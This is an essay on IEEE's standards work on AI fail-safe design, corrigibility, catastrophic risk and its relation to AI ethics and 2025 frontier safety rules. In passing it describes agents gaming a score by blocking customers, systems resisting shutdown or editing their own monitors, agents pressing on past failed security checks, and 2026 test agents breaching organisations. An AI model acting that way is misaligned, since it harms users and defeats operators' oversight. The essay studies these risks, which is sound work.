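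Under such a framework, a developer normally has to produce evidence that the system meets each requirement. Suppose a delivery robot must stop within a metre if it loses track of its position. If it does so in all 300 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that it will fail less than about 1% of the time, because a robot that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That may be enough for a robot that carries pizzas at walking pace, but it would be far too little for a lorry. The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, which is a problem for a machine whose failures come from situations its makers didn't expect.

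Wallace has published a list of 505 sources for the standard and its first extension, 365 of them systematic reviews. He warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard. The working group seems to have read widely, but the list isn't evidence that machines built to the standard fail less often.

### Agents without an obvious safe state

A general-purpose AI agent may run programs, edit files and send messages for many customers. Suppose a company asks one to move 10,000 customer records to a new system, deleting each old record after copying it, and something goes wrong after it has moved 6,000. If the agent stops, staff who use the old system can find only 4,000 customers, but if it continues, it may damage the remaining records.

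The company could have avoided this by telling the agent to copy everything, check the copies and only then delete the originals. The agent could then have stopped safely at any time before the first deletion. Whether an agent can stop safely therefore depends largely on how someone has arranged its task. But the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know in advance what the tasks will be, and no arrangement can undo an e-mail that the agent has already sent.

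*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, includes something like a general safe state, in which the agent stops making changes, preserves the last checkpoint and waits for explicit permission to resume. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports on a simpler approach, instructing agents to quit when a situation is too ambiguous or risky. The instruction made agents substantially safer and hardly reduced their usefulness. But the paper also describes situations in which most or all available actions are risky. If an agent administering a company's computers quits during a cyberattack, for example, the attack continues.

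An agent also has to treat a failure as a reason to stop. In the experiments in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a security service the agent was supposed to use failed the first three times it was called. Several models then went ahead with unprotected operations. In the runs where security got worse after the fault, agents still completed the task 78% of the time, so a company that counted only completed tasks would have recorded most of these lapses as successes. In 68 runs, a tool for checking digital signatures worked and reported that the check had failed, but the agents continued anyway. Better detection would not have helped in those runs, because the agents already had the information.

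These results strengthen the case for a standard on fail-safe design, but they don't show that IEEE 7009 is the right one for agents. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) says that most existing standards assume engineers can write down a system's requirements completely before anyone uses it. This assumption poorly suits systems that change in use, and the paper calls for certification to continue while such a system runs. An agent can change whenever its developer updates the model or a customer connects it to another program.

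Robot standards have a similar gap. *ARC* (2026) points out that ISO's standards test collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a machine can identify the limits of its authority or the orders it should decline. The paper describes IEEE as the most relevant standards body for such questions, but none of the IEEE projects it discusses yet provides a certifiable assessment for machines in real use.

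IEEE 7009 is probably most useful to a company that gives an agent a particular job, such as moving records, because that company can work out at which points in the job the agent can safely stop. The developer of the underlying model can supply a reliable way to pause it, but can't decide for every customer when pausing is safe.

### How this differs from corrigibility

The first draft's AGI committee had wanted corrigible systems, which let their operators shut them down and modify them. Corrigibility resembles fail-safe design but deals with a different problem. The online shop's complaints agent blocked second messages from customers because this raised its score. It had not malfunctioned, so a monitor that looked for broken parts would have found none, and the agent would have gone on making things worse.

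A careful developer could define failure more broadly. If the system were required to let customers reach a person at all times, the blocked form would count as a failure and could trigger a shutdown. But someone would need to think of that requirement beforehand, and the engineers in the example got into trouble because they hadn't thought of blocking.

Fail-safe design also usually assumes that the machine won't interfere with its own safety mechanisms, just as a lift has no reason to interfere with its brakes. The AGI committee worried about systems that would have a reason, because being switched off would lower their scores. If an agent can edit the program that monitors it, that program may not work when the operators need it. One remedy is to put the program out of the agent's reach, for example on a separate machine that can cancel all the agent's passwords. This is ordinary engineering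 and worth doing, but the committee called it a fail-safe, to be used in case the system's goals turn out to be wrong, whereas corrigibility was meant to remove the incentive to resist.

In November 2024, IEEE authorised the same working group to develop an extension, P7009.1. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, it will define capabilities that support interventions when a system shows "anomalous behavior". This could cover more than malfunctions. For example, an overnight fall in repeat complaints from 30 a day to none would be an anomaly, and might prompt an investigation before the customers left. The published scope doesn't mention systems that resist intervention. The extension was still unfinished in June 2026, when *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

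### The 2023 communique

In 2016 the organisers of the Global Initiative wanted to diminish fear of AI. The *Communique of the IEEE Standards Association on Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2023), dated 19 June, instead expressed "deep concern" that current AI technologies were "far from mature and trustworthy". The association feared that flawed systems would become part of daily life before the necessary safeguards were in place.

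It called for detailed information about each model's training data, architecture, guardrails and data policies, and proposed IEEE's own standards as part of the solution. Its example was P7009, the draft standard on fail-safe design. This was an awkward choice, because in June 2023 the project was more than three years behind its original schedule and another year from publication, while IEEE 7001 was already available.

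The communique raised concerns about democratic institutions, social cohesion and children's mental health. It did not discuss AGI or loss of control, or call for a slowdown. ACM's global policy council went further the same month, warning of catastrophic harm. IEEE SA wrote the communique with Thomas Coughlin, then IEEE's president-elect, and described it as the judgement of a group of expert members, which did not necessarily reflect IEEE's views.

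### The Global Initiative 2.0

The initiative's executive committee also agreed in 2023 on a new phase, the Global Initiative 2.0. IEEE describes its aim as a "Safety First Principle", under which developers should build safety into a system's design from the outset rather than merely reduce the risks of the finished system. The report "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance" is meant to make the case for this approach.

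IEEE planned four kinds of work:

- exploring a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models;
- writing toolkits for particular industries and parts of government;
- setting up a community of "AI Safety Champions" to share advice and good practice;
- publicising the existing IEEE 7000 series.

The AGI committee also wanted systems that were safe by design, and explained what it meant by the phrase. The new initiative uses nearly the same words without a comparable definition. A definition would have been useful on the group's page, where IEEE says that safety is well established in reliability engineering but that people often misunderstand it when a system involves society as well as machines.

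It is also hard to see how a designer could get beyond risk. To make the complaints agent safe from the start, an engineer has to ask what it might do to raise its score, which is a risk assessment. The principle's timing is sound, because an engineer who asks before the launch can still change the design. IEEE's description gives more space to disinformation than to any other danger, and it does not mention AGI or loss of control.

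The initiative is an Industry Connections activity under the Standards Association. Its public pages name no chair, and in October 2026 the main page listed no finished report. IEEE wrote the description when the initiative was more than eight years old, so no earlier than April 2024. Two years or so is a long time for a new phase to show only plans, though the group may be doing work it has not made public.

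On 12 February 2026 IEEE authorised P3953, a standards project on the safety and reliability of large language models. The project would fit the first item on the list. The standard is to specify the layers of a system at which developers can intervene, and to describe ways to keep a model within its intended uses. It will not cover users who deliberately use a model for crimes such as cyberattacks or making weapons. The standards committee of IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology is responsible for the project, which may have begun independently of the Global Initiative.

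### P3395 and cascading failures

IEEE's P3395, the *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, has a much bolder subject. It addresses "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". The list matches the four categories in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues released in June 2023, three months before IEEE authorised the project. That paper describes rogue AIs as systems that people can no longer control. Judged by its subject, P3395 is therefore IEEE's closest successor to the missing AGI chapter. But its scope includes only definitions, possible applications described "in general", and a strategy for reducing risk.

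The P3395 working group first met on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Its chair, Marina Cortês, works at an astrophysics institute in Lisbon. *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024), the first of a planned series of white papers, was published the following autumn. Its abstract misprints the project's number as p3995. The paper also describes the group as the first IEEE working group on AI standards, which can't be literally true because work on IEEE 7000 had begun in 2016.

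Their most distinctive concern was that many closely connected AI components could make the world too dependent on cloud computing infrastructure, so that a local fault would spread. Suppose three data centres can each handle 100 units of work and each is handling 80. If one breaks down, its 80 units are split between the other two, which brings each to 120, so they fail as well. If each had been handling only 60, the remaining two would have risen to 90 and kept running, because they had spare capacity that would seem wasteful on a normal day.

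Cortês and colleagues illustrated the danger with the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a faulty update to a security program crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. They called it "cascade-failure-like", and the "-like" is accurate because most of the computers crashed after receiving the same bad update, not because their neighbours had crashed. Spare capacity is little protection against that kind of failure. Sending an update to a few machines first helps more, as does avoiding widespread dependence on one supplier.

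Both kinds of failure could happen with AI that is nowhere near general intelligence. They complicate fail-safe design because a state that is safe for one copy of a system may be dangerous if all the copies enter it at once. If one hospital's agent detects a fault and stops, the staff can take over, but there may not be enough staff to do the work by hand if agents built on the same model stop in thousands of hospitals at the same time.

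The white paper has much less on rogue AI. It gives about a page to AGI, under the heading "The apocalypse", and about another to "doom thinking". Cortês and colleagues wrote that it was hard to separate what models could do from hype on one side and "doomerism" on the other. The organisers of *Ethically Aligned Design* had held a similar view about fear and admiration. Cortês and colleagues also recommended the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, led by Yoshua Bengio, as authoritative. The white paper represents only its authors' views, and later ones may cover loss of control more fully. The ones already announced are on regulation, technology, health care and the effects of the online world on mental health.

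They also pointed out that companies treat most data about their AI projects as proprietary, which makes reliable independent information hard to get. Volunteers can write a good standard for a lift because they can examine lifts, but it is much harder to specify safeguards for a model when only its developer knows how it was trained and what it did in testing.

IEEE still listed P3395 as an active project in April 2026. Projects normally have about four years, which would give the group until sometime in 2027. The standard was therefore probably still unfinished in October 2026.

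### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in an August report. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

No IEEE response to these incidents has been found. In October, the page for the Global Initiative 2.0 did not mention them. This is only weak evidence that IEEE said nothing, because its directors, IEEE-USA or one of the technical societies could have issued a statement.

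IEEE's standards would have offered limited help. P7009.1 is for "operational" systems, and an agent in a test is arguably not yet operational. IEEE 7001 could have made sure that investigators had a good log to read afterwards. IEEE's most relevant published advice was the AGI committee's call in 2016 for secure test environments.

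## Whether joining ethics and safety diluted attention to catastrophic risk

In 2016 IEEE published its volunteers' advice on AGI alongside sections on privacy, jobs and law. By 2019 it had dropped the AGI section, for what it called timing reasons. People who think catastrophic risk is the most important subject in AI may suspect that the joint programme diluted attention to it. IEEE did give the subject less space over time, but it softened its warnings in some places and sharpened them in others. There is very little evidence that these changes led people elsewhere to take the danger less seriously.

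### How much space AGI had

The table counts only the pages the committees wrote and leaves out summaries, biographies and the First Edition's opening guide. An "equal share" is the share of pages AGI would have had if every committee had written the same number.

| Version | Committee pages | AGI pages | AGI share | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2016 | 80 | 7 | 9% | 12.5% (8 sections) |
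| Second draft, 2017 | 244 | 10 | 4% | 8% (13 sections) |
| First Edition, 2019 | 265 | 0 | 0% | 10% (10 chapters) |

The AGI section had less than an equal share of the pages from the start, and in the first draft only the law committee's section was shorter. The AGI section grew by three pages between the two drafts, but it was literally diluted, because the total number of committee pages tripled and its share fell by half. If IEEE had printed the same ten pages in the First Edition, they would have made up less than 4% of it.

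A subject's falling share of pages does not show that IEEE cared less about it. The committee on personal data wrote 12 of the 80 pages in IEEE's first draft (15%) and 14 of the 265 in the First Edition (5%), yet in the same period IEEE made control over one's data one of its eight general principles. The law chapter grew from six pages to 71, more likely because the law committee wrote a great deal and nobody cut it than because IEEE had come to think law much more important than privacy.

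Page counts also can't show whether anyone read a section or acted on it. A principle on the first page may influence more engineers than ten pages in the middle of the document. The drop from ten pages to none is easier to interpret, because a reader who looks up AGI in the First Edition finds no chapter on it.

The count looks worse for IEEE if it includes the weapons committee, which had warned of "scalable weapons of mass destruction". In 2016 the AGI and weapons sections together filled 19 of the 80 pages. IEEE left both out of the First Edition, so the share of the document devoted mainly to harm on a very large scale fell from 24% to zero.

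### Whether IEEE softened the warning

Some of the AGI section's main points seem to reappear in weaker form in the First Edition's general principles, as would be expected if IEEE had reworded the section in milder terms.

| AGI section | Closest general principle in 2019 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable | Guard against misuses and risks "in operation" | The link between capability and danger |
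| Systems should not resist shutdown or modification | Systems should be subordinate to human control | Any reason why a system might resist |
| Developers should know in advance that a system will avoid certain failures | The basis of a decision should be discoverable | Prediction before release |
| Teams should test unsafe systems in secure environments | Makers should provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose | Danger during development |
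| Review boards should follow projects from the start | No equivalent | The whole proposal |

The third column contains most of what was valuable in the AGI section. But the principles and that section existed side by side from the beginning, so the principles can't be a toned-down version of it. In 2016 a different committee wrote that AI must be "verifiably safe and secure", and the AGI committee explained separately why that would be hard to achieve with very capable systems. When the AGI section disappeared, the general statement remained without the explanation.

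The AGI committee didn't soften its own text either. Its second version was blunter in one respect, adding that some AGI designs could probably never be aligned with human interests. The milder language is in the introductory pages. The second draft's overview called AGI "alleged". The First Edition's executive summary lists the warnings about AI that people had raised, starting with privacy, discrimination and loss of skills, and ends with "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". That phrase could also describe much milder harms than the AGI committee had in mind in 2016, when it wrote that small defects in a sufficiently capable system "could have a very large impact".

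Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, concern rose in response to those about nearer harms, such as losing a job or damage to mental health. If they are right, the organisers of *Ethically Aligned Design* may have had good reason to try not to frighten people.

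However, the finding concerns campaigns aimed at the public, and IEEE was writing for engineers. Voters who worry about jobs may support stricter rules on AI in general, some of which might also reduce catastrophic risk, but that worry gives an engineer no reason to test whether a system will interfere with its own off switch. Engineers need to know which failure they are supposed to prevent, so vague wording does more harm in a technical document than in a campaign.

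### What people who disagree can still agree on

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued for joint work in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where judges or legislators sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. The idea has also worked well in bioethics, where committees can approve the rules for a medical trial even if their members hold different moral views. Stix and Maas thought that people concerned with present AI and those concerned with future AI could cooperate on policy in the same way.

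The online shop's complaints agent shows how this might work. Someone in AI ethics wants the agent to keep a log so that a customer can find out why it rejected her complaint. Someone in AI safety wants the log because it would reveal that the agent had begun to block second messages. They can both support a standard that requires logs without agreeing about AGI. IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, is roughly this kind of agreement.

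The approach is attractive because it favours proposals that everyone supports, but this puts work on catastrophic risk at a disadvantage. Almost everyone who fears AGI accepts that biased hiring software harms people, whereas many people who work on bias doubt that AGI is coming. Suppose 30 members of a group of 100 work on safety and the other 70 on ethics. All 100 might vote for a standard on transparency or bias. If only 20 of the 70 take AGI seriously, a proposal on corrigibility gets 50 votes, well short of the 75% that IEEE requires in a ballot, even if nobody is hostile to AGI safety.

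This could explain why IEEE has published standards on transparency, privacy and bias but none on AGI. A simpler possible explanation is that nobody knew how to make a very capable system corrigible, and it is hard to write a standard for something nobody can do. The first explanation is plausible but unproven, since there is no record of a vote in which an AGI proposal failed. It suggests that a joint programme should protect a minority subject in advance, for instance by letting that subject's committee publish separately if the other committees finish first. IEEE allowed for separate publication in 2019 but set no date for it.

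### Four differences behind one distinction

Researchers had begun to discuss the split between the two groups before the First Edition came out. In 2018, Seth Baum called them "presentists" and "futurists" and looked for ways to reconcile them. A year later, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities" and also wanted to connect them.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper for the AIES conference, thought the distinction itself was causing some of the trouble. "Near-term" and "long-term" run together four questions on which people can differ independently:

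- capabilities, or whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts, or whether to look at immediate effects or those much further ahead;
- certainty, or whether to stick to well-understood problems or include speculative ones;
- extremity, or whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each of the four questions is a matter of degree. The rough answers for three sections of the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* are as follows.

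| Section | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Existing | Immediate | Well understood | Mostly moderate |
| Autonomous weapons | Existing or nearly so | Soon | Fairly well understood | Very large |
| AGI and superintelligence | Far more advanced | Later, at an unknown date | Speculative | Very large |

Weapons are usually classed with privacy as a present concern, but the risk they pose is extreme, like that of AGI. Critics who look only at AGI therefore miss part of what the First Edition lost, and defenders who say that IEEE only postponed speculation about the future overlook the weapons chapter.

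The four questions also show when people are arguing about different things. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, replied to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not require superintelligence to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now. Artificial General Intelligence Inc. made much the same mistake as Etzioni in 2017 when it told IEEE that AGI was nowhere near existing.

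A serious objection to early work is that it may not be feasible. Andrew Ng, who had sat on AAAI's 2009 panel, said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot there, so he didn't see how anyone could work on the problem productively. The AGI committee could answer this for some of its proposals, because people can set up a review board or agree on what should trigger a review without knowing what AGI will look like. Ng's objection is stronger against work on corrigibility, where researchers had to guess how future systems would reason.

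Prunkl and Whittlestone also worried that a division into two camps leaves out the topics between them. They said they mostly studied the medium- and long-term effects of fairly near-term systems, because others had neglected these effects. For example, today's software, which relies on large amounts of data, may permanently change what people expect to keep private. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen later addressed a similar gap in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which describes how present harms could make other catastrophes more likely. *Ethically Aligned Design* was well placed to fill this gap because it had experts from both camps, but its committees wrote separate sections and seldom referred to each other's arguments.

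According to the summary of Stix and Maas's paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the real disagreements do not line up neatly with the two camps. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a joint programme. It also weakens the voting example above, which assumed that people in AI ethics differed only in their views on AGI.

### The opposite complaint

Far more people have made the reverse charge, that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises this view, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords took a similar position. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to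 concentrate on cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. But it would not rule out a catastrophe, and noted that no indicators would give early warning of one.

The same paper also argues that neither fear of extinction nor the standard list of immediate harms describes what AI may do in poorer countries. It gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predated large language models. The criticism also applies to IEEE, because few of its early volunteers came from such countries.

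*Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports a subtler version of this argument. One interviewee, from the arts and humanities, said that writers such as Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes AGI easy to talk about. But the risk that is easiest to tell stories about isn't necessarily the greatest. This applies to catastrophic risks as well as smaller ones, because an accident that makes a dull story may get too little attention whatever its size.

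*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. One version holds that such talk creates hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. The paper suggests that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the increase in worry, and it questions whether more investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The argument is stronger where technology executives use distant dangers to resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves, which the paper accepts could be a distraction.

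The same tests apply to the dilution charge. For it to hold, the ethics work must have caused IEEE's AGI work to disappear, and that disappearance must have reduced the attention that people elsewhere paid to catastrophic risk. IEEE published much about ethics and then nothing about AGI, but that sequence alone doesn't establish either point.

### Three experiments on distraction

The best evidence on whether one worry crowds out another comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in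 the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it, but only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range.

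If existential risk were a distraction, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
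| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Only one result in the table, the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, supports distraction. It narrowly misses significance after adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The clearest result is in the opposite direction. People who had read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

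The LessWrong forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* took these experimental results to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Complements are things that people want more of together, while substitutes replace each other. The experiments do suggest that two worries about AI are not substitutes in one person's mind. But a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, whereas a committee with time to discuss only one has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

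The evidence on institutions is patchy. When Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. It looks as if existential risk crowded out other harms, although the organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with those. President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as safety. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the same group was $0.57 million over five years.

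None of this evidence directly tests the charge that work on present harms reduces attention to catastrophe, because it concerns the reverse effect. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read about immediate harms and could have helped test the charge, but the paper discusses the effects of the existential-risk headlines. If worries about AI generally reinforce each other, as the first experiment hints, a joint programme might increase concern about catastrophe. However, an effect of 0.18 points on a five-point scale, after five headlines, is too small to base a strategy on.

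### What would have happened without the initiative

Attention to catastrophic risk from AI did not fall after 2019. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of that year the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The critic therefore has to claim that attention would have risen more without IEEE. That is hard to believe, because other causes were much larger, and ChatGPT alone probably did more to change opinion than every document IEEE has published on AI.

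IEEE also took little effort directly away from AI safety. The AGI committee's few volunteers drew mainly on research that they and their colleagues were publishing anyway. If IEEE had never asked them, they would presumably have spent a few more weeks on that research.

In return, the volunteers reached a different audience. In 2016 a power engineer or a telecommunications lawyer was unlikely to read a paper on corrigibility, and the first draft put the idea into a document from their own professional body. The rebuttal from Artificial General Intelligence Inc. and the arguments at the Japanese workshops show that some people noticed. Those discussions probably would not have happened if IEEE had kept to privacy and robots. The section also made the subject somewhat more respectable.

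The critic can answer that IEEE withdrew the respectability it had given catastrophic risk when it left the subject out of the First Edition in 2019. Readers who knew the drafts might have inferred that IEEE had found the subject not serious enough to include. But most readers of the First Edition had probably never seen the drafts, so any damage was limited. The omission also can't explain how the European Commission's expert group handled IEEE's ideas in its draft guidelines, because the group used an earlier version.

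Without the AGI committee, IEEE would most likely still have published something similar to the First Edition, but would have skipped the two drafts that discussed AGI. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found them converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. None of the five is specifically about catastrophe, although avoiding harm could cover it. The First Edition's principles fit this pattern well.

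A separate IEEE programme on AGI might have done better, because its members could have published when ready instead of waiting for a review of the whole document. But they would have missed readers who came for advice on privacy and found the material on corrigibility by chance. It is also unclear whether IEEE would have started such a programme in 2016, when many engineers thought the subject was science fiction. The joint programme published material on AGI safety twice, but it failed to make anyone responsible for doing so again.

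### The 2016 proposals and the rules of 2025

If IEEE's AGI section had a lasting effect, it was most likely on the rules that now apply to companies building the most capable systems. By 2025 several developers had published safety frameworks, and governments had begun to require them. Three of the AGI committee's proposals have clear counterparts in these rules.

The committee wanted impartial review boards to follow each project from the start. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a new model and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The group's job is more definite than that of the boards IEEE wanted, since the framework specifies what the group reviews and when. But the group is less independent than the committee wanted, because its members work for the company.

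The committee also wanted organisations to decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. OpenAI's framework does this with "High" and "Critical" thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind uses similar "critical capability levels". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess such thresholds. The AGI committee had left open which projects count, but the Act applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

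These triggers differ from the ones IEEE published. Of the committee's three examples, rapid self-improvement appears in the modern frameworks, but a system "dramatically outperforming expectations" generally does not. If a team expects its model to solve 30% of a set of problems and it solves 70%, the committee's trigger would bring in the board, but a company with a fixed threshold of 80% would do nothing. A model that reaches 85%, exactly as forecast, would cross the company's threshold without setting off the committee's trigger, so a sensible framework would have both kinds of trigger.

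The third proposal was that researchers should be able to tell the wider research community about poor safety practices "without fear of retribution". California's law gives this idea legal force but narrows it. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not generally protect a researcher who tells colleagues at a rival laboratory or posts a warning online. In 2016 the committee had imagined something closer to scientific criticism, addressed to other experts. The law better protects companies' secrets, and employees are far more likely to be able to rely on it.

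The resemblance is close enough to make influence worth considering, but nobody seems to have documented any. Good evidence would be a citation in one of the frameworks, a legislative record that mentions IEEE, or a statement from someone who helped write the rules. Without such evidence, a common source is the better explanation. The AGI committee had borrowed the idea of review boards. Paul Christiano, who sat on IEEE's committee, later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team advised Anthropic on its first scaling policy in 2023 and then became METR. Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, co-founded Anthropic. These people could have brought the ideas with them even if IEEE had not published them.

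Shared unusual ideas are better evidence that one document influenced another than shared common ideas are. The most distinctive proposals in IEEE's section were the trigger tied to unexpectedly good performance and the freedom to raise concerns with the whole research community, and the later rules mostly lack them.
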